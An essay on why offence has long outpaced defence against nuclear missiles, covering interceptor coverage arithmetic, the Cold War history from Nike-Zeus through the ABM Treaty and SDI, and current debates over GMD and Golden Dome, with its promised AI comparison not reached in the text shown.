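# Why offence beats defence in nuclear missiles, and what that implies for AI

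## How a nuclear missile flies and how much of an attack today's interceptors cover

Missile defence means destroying a missile, or the warhead it carries, between launch and impact. The United States has pursued it for roughly seventy years and has spent more than $500 billion on it in 2025 dollars, according to *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026). Much of that money went into stopping intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets with a range above 5,500 km that can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. The interceptors now in service could engage only a small share of the warheads that Russia could launch at the United States, and Russia could do little better against an American attack. Many strategists treat this as the standard case of a technology in which offence beats defence, and writers on AI risk have cited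 it as a precedent for other technologies where the same might be true. Whether the nuclear case supports that comparison depends first on how a missile flies and how many interceptors and warheads there are.

### From launch to impact

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop a North Korean attack, includes a missile flight from North Korea to Boston that would cover about 11,000 km in about 40 minutes.

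A nuclear missile's engines burn for the first three to five minutes of flight. During this boost phase, satellites can detect the bright exhaust within a minute of launch, and everything the missile carries is still together, so a single hit would stop all of it. The time available to the defender depends partly on the missile's fuel. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for an estimated 289 seconds, and its newer solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for only about 170. No boost-phase defence exists yet.

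Once the last engine stops, the missile releases the warhead, meaning the nuclear explosive inside its re-entry shell, an object about a metre long. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, the midcourse phase, at more than 7 km per second, or about 25,000 km an hour. The spent final stage and scraps of insulation travel with it, along with any decoys, which are objects the attacker releases to look like the warhead to the defender's sensors. With no air to slow it, a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead, so a decoy can be flimsy. Engineers use the term "discrimination" for telling the warhead from the decoys and debris.

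The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, at an altitude of about 100 km, and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so before the explosion. A defender who waits until then needs interceptors close to the target, and each site can protect at most a metropolitan area or a military base.

Many missiles carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists three warheads for Russia's Yars ICBM, up to six for the submarine-launched Bulava and up to ten for the ageing SS-18. These figures come from the Nuclear Notebook, a running estimate of the world's arsenals by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. MIRVs make the defender's problem much harder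 once the boost phase ends, because a dozen missiles may become 60 warheads within a few minutes, plus any decoys.

An interceptor is a rocket that carries a device to destroy a missile or warhead in flight. In the American interceptors that guard against ICBMs, this device is a kill vehicle, 1.4 metres long, designed to collide with its target. Satellites and forward radars detect the missile's launch, larger radars track the cloud of objects, and controllers on the ground pick a meeting point and fire the interceptor. Its booster accelerates the kill vehicle to about 7.2 km per second and releases it. The kill vehicle then searches the cloud with an infrared sensor, selects an object and steers into its path with small thrusters. It needs no explosive, since a collision at such speeds can wreck a warhead.

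### Which interceptors stand ready

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the only deployed system that defends the continental United States against ICBMs. It has 44 interceptors in silos, 40 at Fort Greely, Alaska, and four at Vandenberg, California. *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, says GMD is meant to protect all 50 states from a "limited" attack. The profile lists 44 interceptors for 2021, and *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025) gives the same total.

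The United States plans to add twenty interceptors, starting in 2028, according to *'First, we will defend the homeland'* (Soofer, 2024), a study that argues for larger American defences. They will be of a new type, the Next Generation Interceptor, which carries several kill vehicles on each rocket. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has called the schedule optimistic.

President Trump began the Golden Dome programme by executive order in January 2025 to defend the United States against every kind of missile attack, but for now it does little to increase the share of an attack that interceptors can cover. Its head, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that the first stage would integrate existing systems by 2028 (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). That stage is meant to defend against surprise attacks on national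 leaders and attacks by states such as North Korea. The companies competing to build space-based interceptors will start flight tests in 2027.

Two other American systems, both designed for shorter-range missiles, might help GMD. The Navy's Aegis ships carry an interceptor called the SM-3 IIA, which destroyed one ICBM-range target in November 2020 under conditions that favoured the defence. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency estimates that it would take about fourteen Aegis sites to protect as much territory as GMD does. The United States planned to have 60 ships capable of missile defence by late 2023, and the American Physical Society estimates that these could hold anywhere from scores to hundreds of SM-3 IIAs. However, the ships would have to be in the right waters at the right time, and the Navy has other uses for them. The Army's THAAD, a mobile land-based system, has a range of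 about 200 km. Nobody has tested it against an ICBM warhead, and it would need a faster interceptor with twice the range before such a test would make sense.

Russia has a ring of 68 interceptors around Moscow. NATO calls the type Gazelle, and it entered service in 1986. The interceptors carry nuclear explosives of about 10 kilotons instead of kill vehicles, so they don't have to hit their targets directly. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the explosives are normally kept in central storage. Soofer thinks the ring probably shields part of Russia's ICBM force as well as the capital. China is developing a midcourse defence, which the Pentagon judges may "possibly" work against ICBMs.

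### How many warheads they would face

The Notebook's researchers count a warhead as deployed if it is on a missile or at a bomber base, ready for use at short notice. Their figures for 2026 come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page they have since updated. The breakdown by launcher comes from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) and *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*.

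| Country | Deployed strategic warheads | On ICBMs | On submarine missiles | At bomber bases | Military stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 892 | 704 | 200 | 4,400 |
| United States | 1,670 | 400 | 970 | 300 | 3,700 |
| China | 34 | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | 620 |
| North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

All of these figures are estimates, some less certain than others. The American row leaves out about 100 shorter-range bombs at bases in Europe. The Russian figures rest partly on data that Moscow stopped sharing in 2022, and they could rise. New START, the treaty that capped both countries' deployed warheads, expired in February 2026. Russia says it will keep to the limits for now, but Kristensen and colleagues calculate that it could in theory deploy up to 60 per cent more warheads on the launchers it already has. Arming the bombers would take hours or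 days, while loading the submarines would take months and refitting the ICBMs would take several years.

China's figure of 34 needs the most care. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, believe that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from the launchers, so the figure describes an ordinary day rather than what China could launch after weeks of crisis. Their table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* lists 409 warheads for ICBMs and 72 for submarine missiles, 481 in all. Even governments that share intelligence disagree about the size of North Korea's arsenal. Aris (2026), in *North Korea fires 10 missiles as Seoul doubles Trump's warhead estimate*, reports that South Korea's defence minister put it at 80 to 120 weapons in August 2026, the same week that Trump put it at 57.

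### The coverage sum

Coverage is the share of incoming warheads that the defender can fire at. GMD's operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, because any single shot may miss. At four per object, the system's 44 interceptors can engage 11 objects before they run out.

The table below compares those 11 with attacks of different sizes. The coercive strike, an example Lamb and Grego take from Soofer, consists of a dozen Russian or Chinese missiles carrying 60 warheads in total. The submarine is one of Russia's eight Bulava boats and carries 16 missiles with six warheads each. The last row leaves out Russia's bombers, whose cruise missiles and bombs GMD cannot engage. Every row favours the defence by assuming that the attacker uses no decoys.

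| Attack on the United States | Warheads | Covered at four interceptors each | Covered at one interceptor each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten North Korean ICBMs, one warhead each | 10 | 10 (100%) | 10 (100%) |
| Twenty North Korean ICBMs, one warhead each | 20 | 11 (55%) | 20 (100%) |
| Limited coercive strike | 60 | 11 (18%) | 44 (73%) |
| One fully loaded Russian submarine | 96 | 11 (11%) | 44 (46%) |
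| Russia's deployed missile warheads | 1,596 | 11 (0.7%) | 44 (2.8%) |

The 11 warheads that GMD can cover are 0.6 per cent of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, including bomber weapons. GMD covers a slightly larger share of the submarine's load if each missile carries four warheads, as Kristensen and colleagues think they currently do. The submarine then carries 64 warheads, and GMD covers 17 per cent of them.

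The right-hand column shows the best case for the defender. It assumes that every interceptor hits and that the defender, knowing this, fires only one at each warhead. In a full Russian attack, that defender destroys 44 warheads and 1,552 arrive. The arguments about GMD's mixed test record matter a good deal for North Korea, but the result for Russia would be much the same if every test had succeeded.

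Current plans would not change the order of magnitude either. Suppose that the United States fields 20 of the new interceptors, that each carries six kill vehicles (a number chosen only for illustration), and that all of these and the existing 44 interceptors hit separate warheads. They would destroy 164 of Russia's 1,596 missile warheads, about a tenth. If instead the Navy had 400 SM-3 IIAs in exactly the right places, GMD and the ships together could engage 111 objects, using four interceptors on each. That number equals 7 per cent of Russia's missile warheads, but it is more than one submarine carries, and serious arguments for expansion tend to be about attacks of that size.

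American policy has long been to deter Russia and China with the threat of retaliation and to size the interceptor force for North Korea. GMD can cover the North Korean attack in the top row of the table, but the margin is thin. If the operators fire five interceptors at each object instead of four, they cover only eight of ten warheads. If each missile also releases one decoy that passes for a warhead, GMD can cover only 11 of the 20 objects, even at four interceptors each. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, judges that North Korea's largest missile, the Hwasong-17, may be able to carry up to four warheads. Ten such missiles would bring 40 warheads, of which GMD could cover about a quarter. North Korea has not yet shown that it can deliver several warheads on one ICBM, and its test of the technology in June 2024 probably failed.

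Saturation is strategists' term for an attack with more targets than the defender can engage. It means the defender has too few shots, but published claims about missile defence often don't distinguish this from shots that miss. If GMD engages 11 of the submarine's 96 warheads and destroys nine, its coverage is 11 per cent. Its interception rate is 82 per cent of the warheads engaged, or 9 per cent of those launched, and an official could truthfully quote either number. Leakage, the number of warheads that get past the defence, is 87, or 91 per cent of those launched. The single-shot kill probability is a separate measure, the chance that one interceptor destroys its one target. It must be lower than 82 per cent here if several interceptors had independent chances at each warhead.

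### Two meanings of "offence-dominant"

Low coverage does not by itself prove that offence has the advantage, because the United States might simply have bought very few interceptors. People also use the term "offence-dominant" for two different claims, and in the nuclear case one can be true without the other.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two senses in which offence can have the advantage. The first concerns cost, and offence has this advantage if a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on offence. The second concerns timing, and offence has it if a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first than to wait.

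Nuclear missiles look offence-dominant on cost, partly because a defender firing at GMD's rate must add four interceptors to keep pace with each warhead or convincing decoy the attacker adds. The attacker also picks the targets and the moment, so the defender has to be ready everywhere. A single warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, so the American Physical Society holds that a defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect. But the society's study group says that which side is ahead at any moment depends on what the defence costs, what evading it costs, and how much each side is willing to spend. A rich defender could in principle outspend a poor attacker by enough to keep pace.

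The answer is different for timing because a state that has been hit may still be able to launch a nuclear retaliation, called a second strike. If enough of its weapons would survive, the attacker gains nothing worth having by going first, and the prospect of retaliation should keep it from attacking. Preventing an attack through this threat is called deterrence, and it doesn't require any means of blocking the attack.

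The largest powers can count on a second strike mainly because of their submarines, which an attacker must find before it can destroy them. If a Russian surprise attack wiped out every American silo and bomber base and two-thirds of the warheads on submarines, about 320 warheads would remain. Even if each of the 68 interceptors around Moscow stopped one, about 250 would get through, and most of Russia has no comparable shield. Interceptors are too scarce to protect either the target's cities from the attack or the attacker's cities from retaliation. Jervis concluded that secure retaliation has much the same effect as a strong defence. Although neither side can protect its people, neither has a reason to attack.

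All of this depends on the second strike being secure, and for smaller arsenals it may not be. If an American first strike left an opponent with ten missiles, each with one warhead and no decoys, 44 interceptors would be enough, as the top row of the table shows. A defence that would be nearly useless against a full attack could therefore matter a great deal against the missiles that survive a first strike. The American Physical Society says that GMD and the planned Aegis interceptors together would far outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. China has been building hundreds of new silos, possibly so that more of its missiles would survive. Soofer worries about the reverse, that Russia and China together might one day destroy too much of the American force on the ground, so he wants interceptors to guard American missiles and command posts.

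## The case that offence beats defence, and how it was first made

Many physicists and some American defence officials have argued that the United States would gain little against a major nuclear power by buying more interceptors, because the other side could enlarge its attack enough to destroy about as much as before. They worked out this argument in the 1950s and 1960s, when the US Army first proposed to defend American cities against missiles. Critics of Golden Dome make much the same argument today.

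### The argument in five premises

The argument is strongest as a claim about protecting cities from a country such as Russia.

1. One warhead that gets through is a catastrophe, which is why the American Physical Society demands near-perfection of any defence.
2. The attacker moves second and can see the defence. Major weapons take a decade or more to develop and deploy, which gives what the society calls "intelligent and adaptable human adversaries" time to find a way past them.
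3. Adding warheads or decoys costs less than adding interceptors. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research under President Reagan, told Congress that "any defensive system can be overcome with proliferation and decoys, decoys, decoys, decoys". The physicists Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984), in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, quoted him and calculated that one missile could release 100 balloons weighing 100 grams each.
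4. The attacker can blind the defender's sensors. Robert McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, explained that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere creates something like an opaque cloud, which radar cannot see into or through. An attacker could set one off deliberately, and a defender whose interceptors carried nuclear explosives might do it by accident.
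5. Nobody can test the whole system under real conditions. Bethe and colleagues wrote that its reliability "would remain a mystery until the fateful moment at which it was attacked".

If all this is right, no affordable defence can protect a country's cities from a major nuclear power that is determined to keep them at risk. People who hold this view usually add that trying makes things worse, because the rival will build more weapons in response and both sides will waste their money.

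The argument depends heavily on the demand for near-perfection, which applies to defending cities. Missile silos don't need such a good defence, because if half of them survive, the missiles inside can still retaliate. Both McNamara and Bethe's group accepted that a leaky defence could be useful there. Bethe and colleagues also allowed that the premise about cost might one day fail, if a defence became so cheap and robust that adding missiles or decoys would be futile, though they saw no sign of one. The attacker can't rehearse against the real defence either. That uncertainty might deter an attack, but it might also lead a cautious rival to build far more missiles than it needs, which is what Bethe and colleagues expected of the Soviet Union.

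### Nike-Zeus, Nike-X and the Soviet reply

The Army began its first system, Nike-Zeus, in 1955. Its interceptors carried nuclear explosives, like those around Moscow today. In 1959 the Army proposed protecting 35 areas with 120 batteries for $13 billion to $14 billion. Each battery would typically have had 50 interceptors, for a total of about 6,000. The crews would have fired three at every attacking missile.

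President Eisenhower refused to build Nike-Zeus before the Army had tested it. McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, thought the design was poor. Its radars had to turn mechanically and could follow only a few objects at a time, so an attacker could overwhelm it by sending many at once. The interceptor was so slow that crews had to launch it long before the target reached the atmosphere, where air resistance would separate the warhead from the decoys. McNamara later judged that if the country had built the system, most of it would have had to be torn out almost before it worked.

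The Army's next design, Nike-X, fixed many of these faults. New radars steered their beams electronically and could track many more objects. A short-range interceptor called Sprint could climb 24 km in ten seconds, so defenders could wait to launch it until the air had stripped away light decoys. A second interceptor, Spartan, would fly more than 700 km and destroy warheads in space with X-rays. About a dozen Spartan batteries could give the whole country some cover, so an attacker could no longer just aim at undefended places.

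McNamara agreed that Nike-X was much better than Nike-Zeus, but he thought the Soviet Union would cancel out most of the benefit. His staff estimated how many Americans would die in 1976 if the Soviet Union struck first, with and without a Soviet response to the defence. The estimates assume that the United States also improved its fallout shelters and its defences against bombers.

| American defence | Cost of Nike-X | Deaths if the Soviets do not respond | Deaths if they add missiles |
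|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 million | – |
| Whole country lightly, plus 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million (200 missiles added) |
| Whole country lightly, plus 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million (650 missiles added) |

McNamara warned that the estimates were highly sensitive to small changes in the pattern of attack. They also assumed that the interceptors worked well, which favoured the defence. Even so, 200 additional Soviet missiles would have cancelled most of the gain from the smaller system.

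His cost figures were less one-sided than the argument's third premise suggests. They depended on how many Americans the Soviets thought they had to be able to kill in retaliation to deter an American attack. If the number was 22 million, the Soviets could offset every $4 of American defence with $1 of missiles. At 44 million the two sides would spend the same, and at 66 million the Soviets would have to spend about $1.67 for each American dollar.

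*Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) records McNamara telling President Johnson that the Soviets would aim for something like 80 million deaths. At that level, McNamara's table implies that defence was cheaper than offence. However, he expected the American system to cost 50 to 100 per cent more than planned. If the table used the planned costs and the true cost was double, the Soviets would have spent about 83 cents per American dollar even at 66 million deaths. So the case against Nike-X rested partly on an uncertain comparison of costs, and partly on McNamara's confidence that the Soviets would pay whatever it took. He told Johnson it was "inconceivable" that they would not react.

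General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed. He said that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet response, that any response would divert Soviet resources, and that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. A Defense Science Board task force (1966) also sided with the military, and thought that money for missile defence might buy substantially more deterrence than a major upgrade of American missiles. But State Department historians describe widespread agreement within the government that Nike-X could not stop an all-out attack. Officials and advisers disagreed about whether saving some lives would justify the expense, and about how long the system would be able to save them.

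Later in the same meeting General John McConnell of the Air Force argued for a new ICBM. He said the United States could make the Soviets spend $80 million on defence by spending $2.5 million on offence. McNamara replied that he had been making the same point about Nike-X.

### McNamara's speech and the fight over Sentinel

Johnson kept asking for a middle way, and McNamara offered one. A light version of Nike-X, costing about $4 billion, might protect some missile silos and stop an accidental launch or a small Chinese attack. He estimated that if China had 75 missiles, the light system would reduce American deaths from 10 million to one million.

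McNamara announced this system, soon named Sentinel, in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, in a speech that mostly explained why a larger one would fail. In *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) based American security on "assured destruction", a second strike that would do unacceptable damage to any attacker. He said 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. He said that if the United States built a heavy defence, the Soviets would want "to so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon".

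The decision to build Sentinel did not fit well with that reasoning. McNamara conceded there were only "marginal grounds" for it, and according to Time's *The ABM*, domestic politics had mattered at least as much to Johnson as foreign threats. An expert at the Rand Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, said in Time's *The Missing Card* that the decision was more diplomatic than defensive, since it gave the United States something to bargain with.

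In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, physicists who had both worked on nuclear weapons and advised the government, made their objections public in *Scientific American*, an unusual step for advisers of their rank. Bethe and colleagues later summarised the scientists' case. The technical argument was that decoys and other tricks could deceive the proposed systems, and that an attacker could destroy their exposed radars first. The strategic argument was that the Soviet Union could add enough missiles to get through whatever the United States built. Most of the scientists who joined the debate came to agree.

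Many people who lived near the proposed sites objected more simply to having interceptors close to their homes. Mack, a critic of the system at the University of Washington, wrote to local newspapers and city officials to find out where the Army meant to put them. According to *Stopping Sentinel* (2019), he showed that at least seven of the first ten announced locations had proposed sites very close to population centres. In March 1969 President Nixon changed the plan to a new system, Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos, where a defence that let some missiles through could still be worth having. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) opposed that version too, calling it piecemeal.

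### How the United States and Britain planned to beat Moscow's defences

While Americans argued about their own missile defence, the Soviet Union was building one. In 1968 it began operating nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow, the first generation of the system there today. American war planners now had to find a way to overcome it, as McNamara had expected the Soviets to do if the United States built a defence.

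The planners chose to attack the defence itself before anything else. *The Protection Paradox* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Norris, 2004) reports, from declassified documents, that they gave high priority to every part of the system, including early-warning radars far from Moscow. Minuteman ICBMs and submarine-launched Polaris missiles would hit those distant radars first and then the radars around the city. The plan used more than 100 Minuteman missiles, and researchers writing for the Federation of American Scientists estimated that it involved about 130 warheads with the combined power of 115 million tonnes of TNT. In a later version, planners aimed 69 warheads at a single new radar, according to a former officer cited by the National Security Archive.

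The plan is good evidence that a rich attacker can overwhelm a small defence, at least in theory. But the defence still made the attacker commit missiles and money. The planners set aside more than a tenth of the 1,000 Minuteman launchers that the United States had in 1967 to suppress one city's interceptors. By late 1966 the Pentagon had also spent about $1.2 billion on decoys and other aids to penetration. General McConnell told Johnson that the Soviet effort was therefore "not wholly wasted". McNamara answered that the United States had overreacted, and that the Soviet interceptors had not saved Soviet lives.

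Another response, putting MIRVs on American missiles, lasted longer. Bethe and colleagues describe MIRVs as having originally been the ideal countermeasure to missile defence. In the budget for 1967, McNamara's Pentagon proposed a new Minuteman with three of these warheads, partly as insurance against a full-scale Soviet missile defence. By the mid-1970s the American ICBM force carried about 2,200 warheads, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008).

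The Moscow interceptors were probably not the only reason for MIRVs, because several accurate warheads on one missile are also useful for destroying an enemy's silos. McNamara feared that the Soviets would use them this way, and calculated that in the worst case, large Soviet missiles with six warheads each could leave only 90 Minutemen intact by 1974. *US Ballistic Missile Defenses, 2019* (2019) says only that the wish to overwhelm Moscow's defences "helped stimulate" multiple warheads, which led to a massive build-up in the 1970s and 1980s.

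Britain had too few missiles to exhaust Moscow's interceptors, as the United States could. Its governments still held to what officials called the Moscow Criterion. According to *The British Labour Government and the development of Chevaline, 1974–79* (2010), this required British missiles to be able to penetrate the city's defences even without American support. In 1970 Britain began a secret programme, later named Chevaline, to improve its Polaris missiles, largely with decoys.

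The improved missiles entered service only in 1982, after long delays and rising costs. The Wilson Center's *The UK Strategic Nuclear Deterrent and the Chevaline Program* notes that critics also attacked the government for hiding the project from proper parliamentary scrutiny. Britain did find a way to counter Moscow's interceptors, but it took twelve years. The premise that decoys are cheap holds better for a superpower with large missiles and a big testing programme than for a small nuclear state.

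### The ABM Treaty and the end of Safeguard

By 1972 both governments had accepted enough of McNamara's reasoning to limit defence. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow that May. It banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It also banned the development of interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space. A 1974 protocol reduced the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States chose the silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota, where it was building Safeguard.

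Safeguard reached full operation on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to close it. With a single site and at most 100 interceptors, the system could not have withstood a large attack by the MIRVed missiles that the Soviet Union was starting to deploy, and an attacker could have blinded it by destroying its few large radars. Congress did not think the system was worth its running costs. The United States had already used its missile defence as leverage in negotiating the ABM Treaty, which would remain in force without it.

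The treaty's supporters hoped that once neither side feared the other's defences, neither would need more missiles. But the arms agreement that accompanied the treaty limited missile launchers without restricting MIRVs, and both countries went on adding warheads in the 1970s. Bethe and colleagues complained that in a logical world governments would have abandoned MIRVs once the treaty had removed their original purpose. The American Physical Society counts the fear of defences as an important cause of the Cold War build-up, but one of several. The arsenals' continued growth after 1972, even though defences were not growing, supports that view.

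### Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He wanted to replace the threat of retaliation with a defence that would stop missiles before they reached the United States or its allies. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, began as a five-year research programme costing $26 billion. Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025) puts the promised cost of the whole system at around $70 billion.

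Bethe, Garwin and two colleagues argued in 1984 that a missile defence of the whole nation would fail. Each superpower could send about 10,000 warheads in a major attack, and the defence would have to stop virtually all of them. No single layer of interceptors could do that, so the defence would need several. The first layer would have to destroy most of the missiles in their boost phase, because otherwise the next would face hundreds of thousands of objects in space.

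Only weapons in space could reach Soviet missiles early enough, so SDI's researchers studied lasers, particle beams and small homing rockets. One proposal was to launch X-ray lasers, each powered by a nuclear explosion, from submarines as soon as an attack began. Bethe and colleagues thought the Soviets could counter all of these. They could build missiles that finished burning in 50 seconds, compared with 180 seconds for a modern American ICBM. They could also dig cheap fake silos and fill them with rockets that carried no warheads, or release pellets in the path of the defence's satellites. In a head-on collision in orbit, a one-ounce pellet would go through 15 cm of steel.

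SDI never produced the system Reagan described. His successor, George H. W. Bush, scaled SDI down to a plan called Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, which was meant to stop small attacks. President Trump, in his order creating Golden Dome, blamed SDI's failure on early cancellation. Moric (2025), in *Dome of Delusion*, disputes this, saying the programme could not meet its technical requirements even after the government scaled it down. Cost was also a problem, because Reagan's arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, had insisted that any defence be cheaper to expand than the attack it was meant to stop.

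The programme's failure supports the critics' technical case more than their strategic one. Bethe and colleagues predicted that SDI would "inevitably" lead to a large increase in Soviet missiles. Moric thinks it did encourage a build-up, but the United States never deployed the defence and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so nobody found out how far the Soviets would have gone to defeat a working system. The decade did produce a new way of stopping warheads. In June 1984 an Army interceptor carrying no explosive destroyed a dummy warhead over the Pacific by colliding with it, and GMD's kill vehicles work on the same principle.

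### After the treaty

In the 1990s the United States turned its attention to smaller opponents. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 called for protection against a "limited" attack, which meant a few missiles from a country such as North Korea or an accidental launch by Russia or China. The ABM Treaty still prohibited a defence of the whole country. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, fear of terrorists and hostile small states gave President George W. Bush the political support to abandon the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2002. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from the law. Russia and China have since developed weapons designed to get past American defences, and critics see this as the action and reaction that McNamara described.

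The American Physical Society's 2025 study is the most detailed recent statement of the technical case. It deals only with North Korea and assumes one warhead per missile, yet it concludes that American defences have a low capability now and probably will for the next 15 years. A large Russian attack would be far harder to stop than ten simple missiles.

Lamb and Grego wrote in October 2026 that there was no prospect, for the foreseeable future, of a system that could defeat a major attack by Russia or China. In January, Grego (2026) had called the Golden Dome project "technically unrealistic in practice, profoundly destabilizing and wildly expensive" in *Congress Should Rein in Foolhardy Pursuit of Golden Dome Program*. Frederick Lamb chaired the society's study and Laura Grego co-chaired it, so these are not independent opinions. However, Moric lists three earlier reports, by the Federation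 of American Scientists, the National Academy of Sciences and the Union of Concerned Scientists, that also gave American defences almost no chance against a large Russian or Chinese attack.

Critics also worry that the government will know less about whether Golden Dome works than it did about earlier systems. In Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?*, the physicist David Wright said that the Pentagon had gutted the office that would have overseen its testing. It had also exempted the programme from rules that normally require a weapon to pass tests before the government buys it.

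The society and its two lead authors, Lamb and Grego, all cite the money already spent as evidence. The society puts it at about $400 billion since 1957, in 2020 dollars, and Lamb and Grego put it at more than $500 billion, in 2025 dollars. Inflation accounts for nearly all of the difference, since American prices rose by about a quarter between those years.

They say the United States has spent that sum without showing that it can intercept even one warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. But the country did not spend all of that money, or all seventy years, trying to protect itself from the Soviet Union and Russia. Some of the money paid for defences against shorter-range missiles, and for thirty of those years the ABM Treaty prohibited the United States from deploying a national defence.

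## The case for building missile defences anyway

Most advocates of larger American defences accept that no shield could protect the country's cities from everything Russia could launch, and want defences for more limited purposes. Soofer argues in a 2024 study, which had contributions from Tom Karako of CSIS and others, that interceptors should strengthen the threat of retaliation without replacing it. He and Matthew Costlow made a shorter version of the case in 2023, in the Atlantic Council's *US Homeland Missile Defense*. Peters (2025) goes further in the Heritage Foundation's *A Missile Defense Review for the United States*. He wants interceptors in space that could engage missiles from any adversary, and he expects defence to become as important to American strategy as nuclear weapons are.

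All three regard the country's present exposure as at least partly a choice. The United States plans to defend itself against Russian cruise missiles but relies on retaliation to deter Russian ballistic missiles, and Soofer thinks this distinction no longer makes sense. Critics answer that the country has no choice about its exposure to a full Russian attack, because no affordable defence would work. The two sides disagree less about defending against smaller attacks.

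### The attacks that advocates want to stop

The table below gives an example for each of five aims. The last column shows how many interceptors the United States would need if it fired four at each warhead, as it would with GMD, and the attacker used no decoys.

| Aim | Example | Warheads | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an accidental launch | One fully loaded Russian SS-18 | 10 | 40 |
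| Stop a North Korean attack | Twenty missiles, one warhead each | 20 | 80 |
| Defeat a limited coercive strike | A dozen Russian or Chinese missiles | 60 | 240 |
| Stop an unauthorised launch by a submarine crew | 16 Russian missiles | 96 | 384 |
| Limit the damage in a full war | All of Russia's deployed missile warheads | 1,596 | 6,384 |

The 44 interceptors in service are enough only for the accidental launch. Soofer recommends a defence sized to about 100 Russian or Chinese warheads, which would cover every example except the full war. At GMD's rate of four interceptors per warhead, that defence would need about 400 interceptors, nine times as many as the United States has. It might need fewer if the Next Generation Interceptor, with its several kill vehicles, works as planned.

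The argument for defence is simplest for an accidental launch. A threat to retaliate can't deter a launch that nobody ordered, and carrying it out could start the war that both sides wanted to avoid. Even one working interceptor would be worth having then. However, a missile launched by mistake would still release any decoys it carried, so the 40 interceptors in the table are a minimum.

Costlow and Soofer argue that a crisis with North Korea would be more dangerous if the United States relied only on nuclear deterrence, which some members of Congress and analysts think would be enough. If North Korea seemed about to launch, a president without interceptors could prevent damage only by striking first, and the signs of an imminent attack might be hard to tell from posturing. With interceptors, the president could wait. This is a good argument, but it weakens if the United States also plans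 to destroy North Korean missiles before launch, which the Pentagon calls "missile defeat". Costlow and Soofer acknowledge that this might also require a president to act first on uncertain intelligence. They would rather rely on interceptors until the early 2030s, while Soofer's later study recommends combining interceptors with missile defeat.

They also worry about America's allies. The United States has promised to defend South Korea and Japan, but either government may doubt that a president would risk an American city to do so. Soofer thinks that allies who lost confidence might make concessions to their neighbours or build their own nuclear weapons. A defence that could reliably stop North Korea's missiles would make the American promise easier to believe. The effect would be smaller against Russia or China, since a president would know that either country could overwhelm the defence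 by launching more missiles.

### How a defence that leaks could still deter

Strategists distinguish two ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation, while deterrence by denial relies on persuading the attacker that the attack will fail. Soofer wants an enemy to expect both failure and retaliation, so that an attack would look "futile and fatal". He argues that a defence that lets some missiles through can still deter an attack if it leaves the attacker too unsure of success to take the risk.

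Advocates apply this mainly to what they call a coercive strike. Peters describes Russia or China losing a conventional war to the United States. To escape defeat, the losing country fires a small number of conventional or low-yield nuclear weapons at important targets on American soil. It wants to do enough damage to frighten American leaders into giving way, especially with the threat of more to follow, but not so much that they respond with overwhelming force. Costlow and Soofer fear that the threat of retaliation is least believable here, because an enemy might doubt that a president would start a nuclear war over a small attack. They say that without defences, the attacker gets a "free ride".

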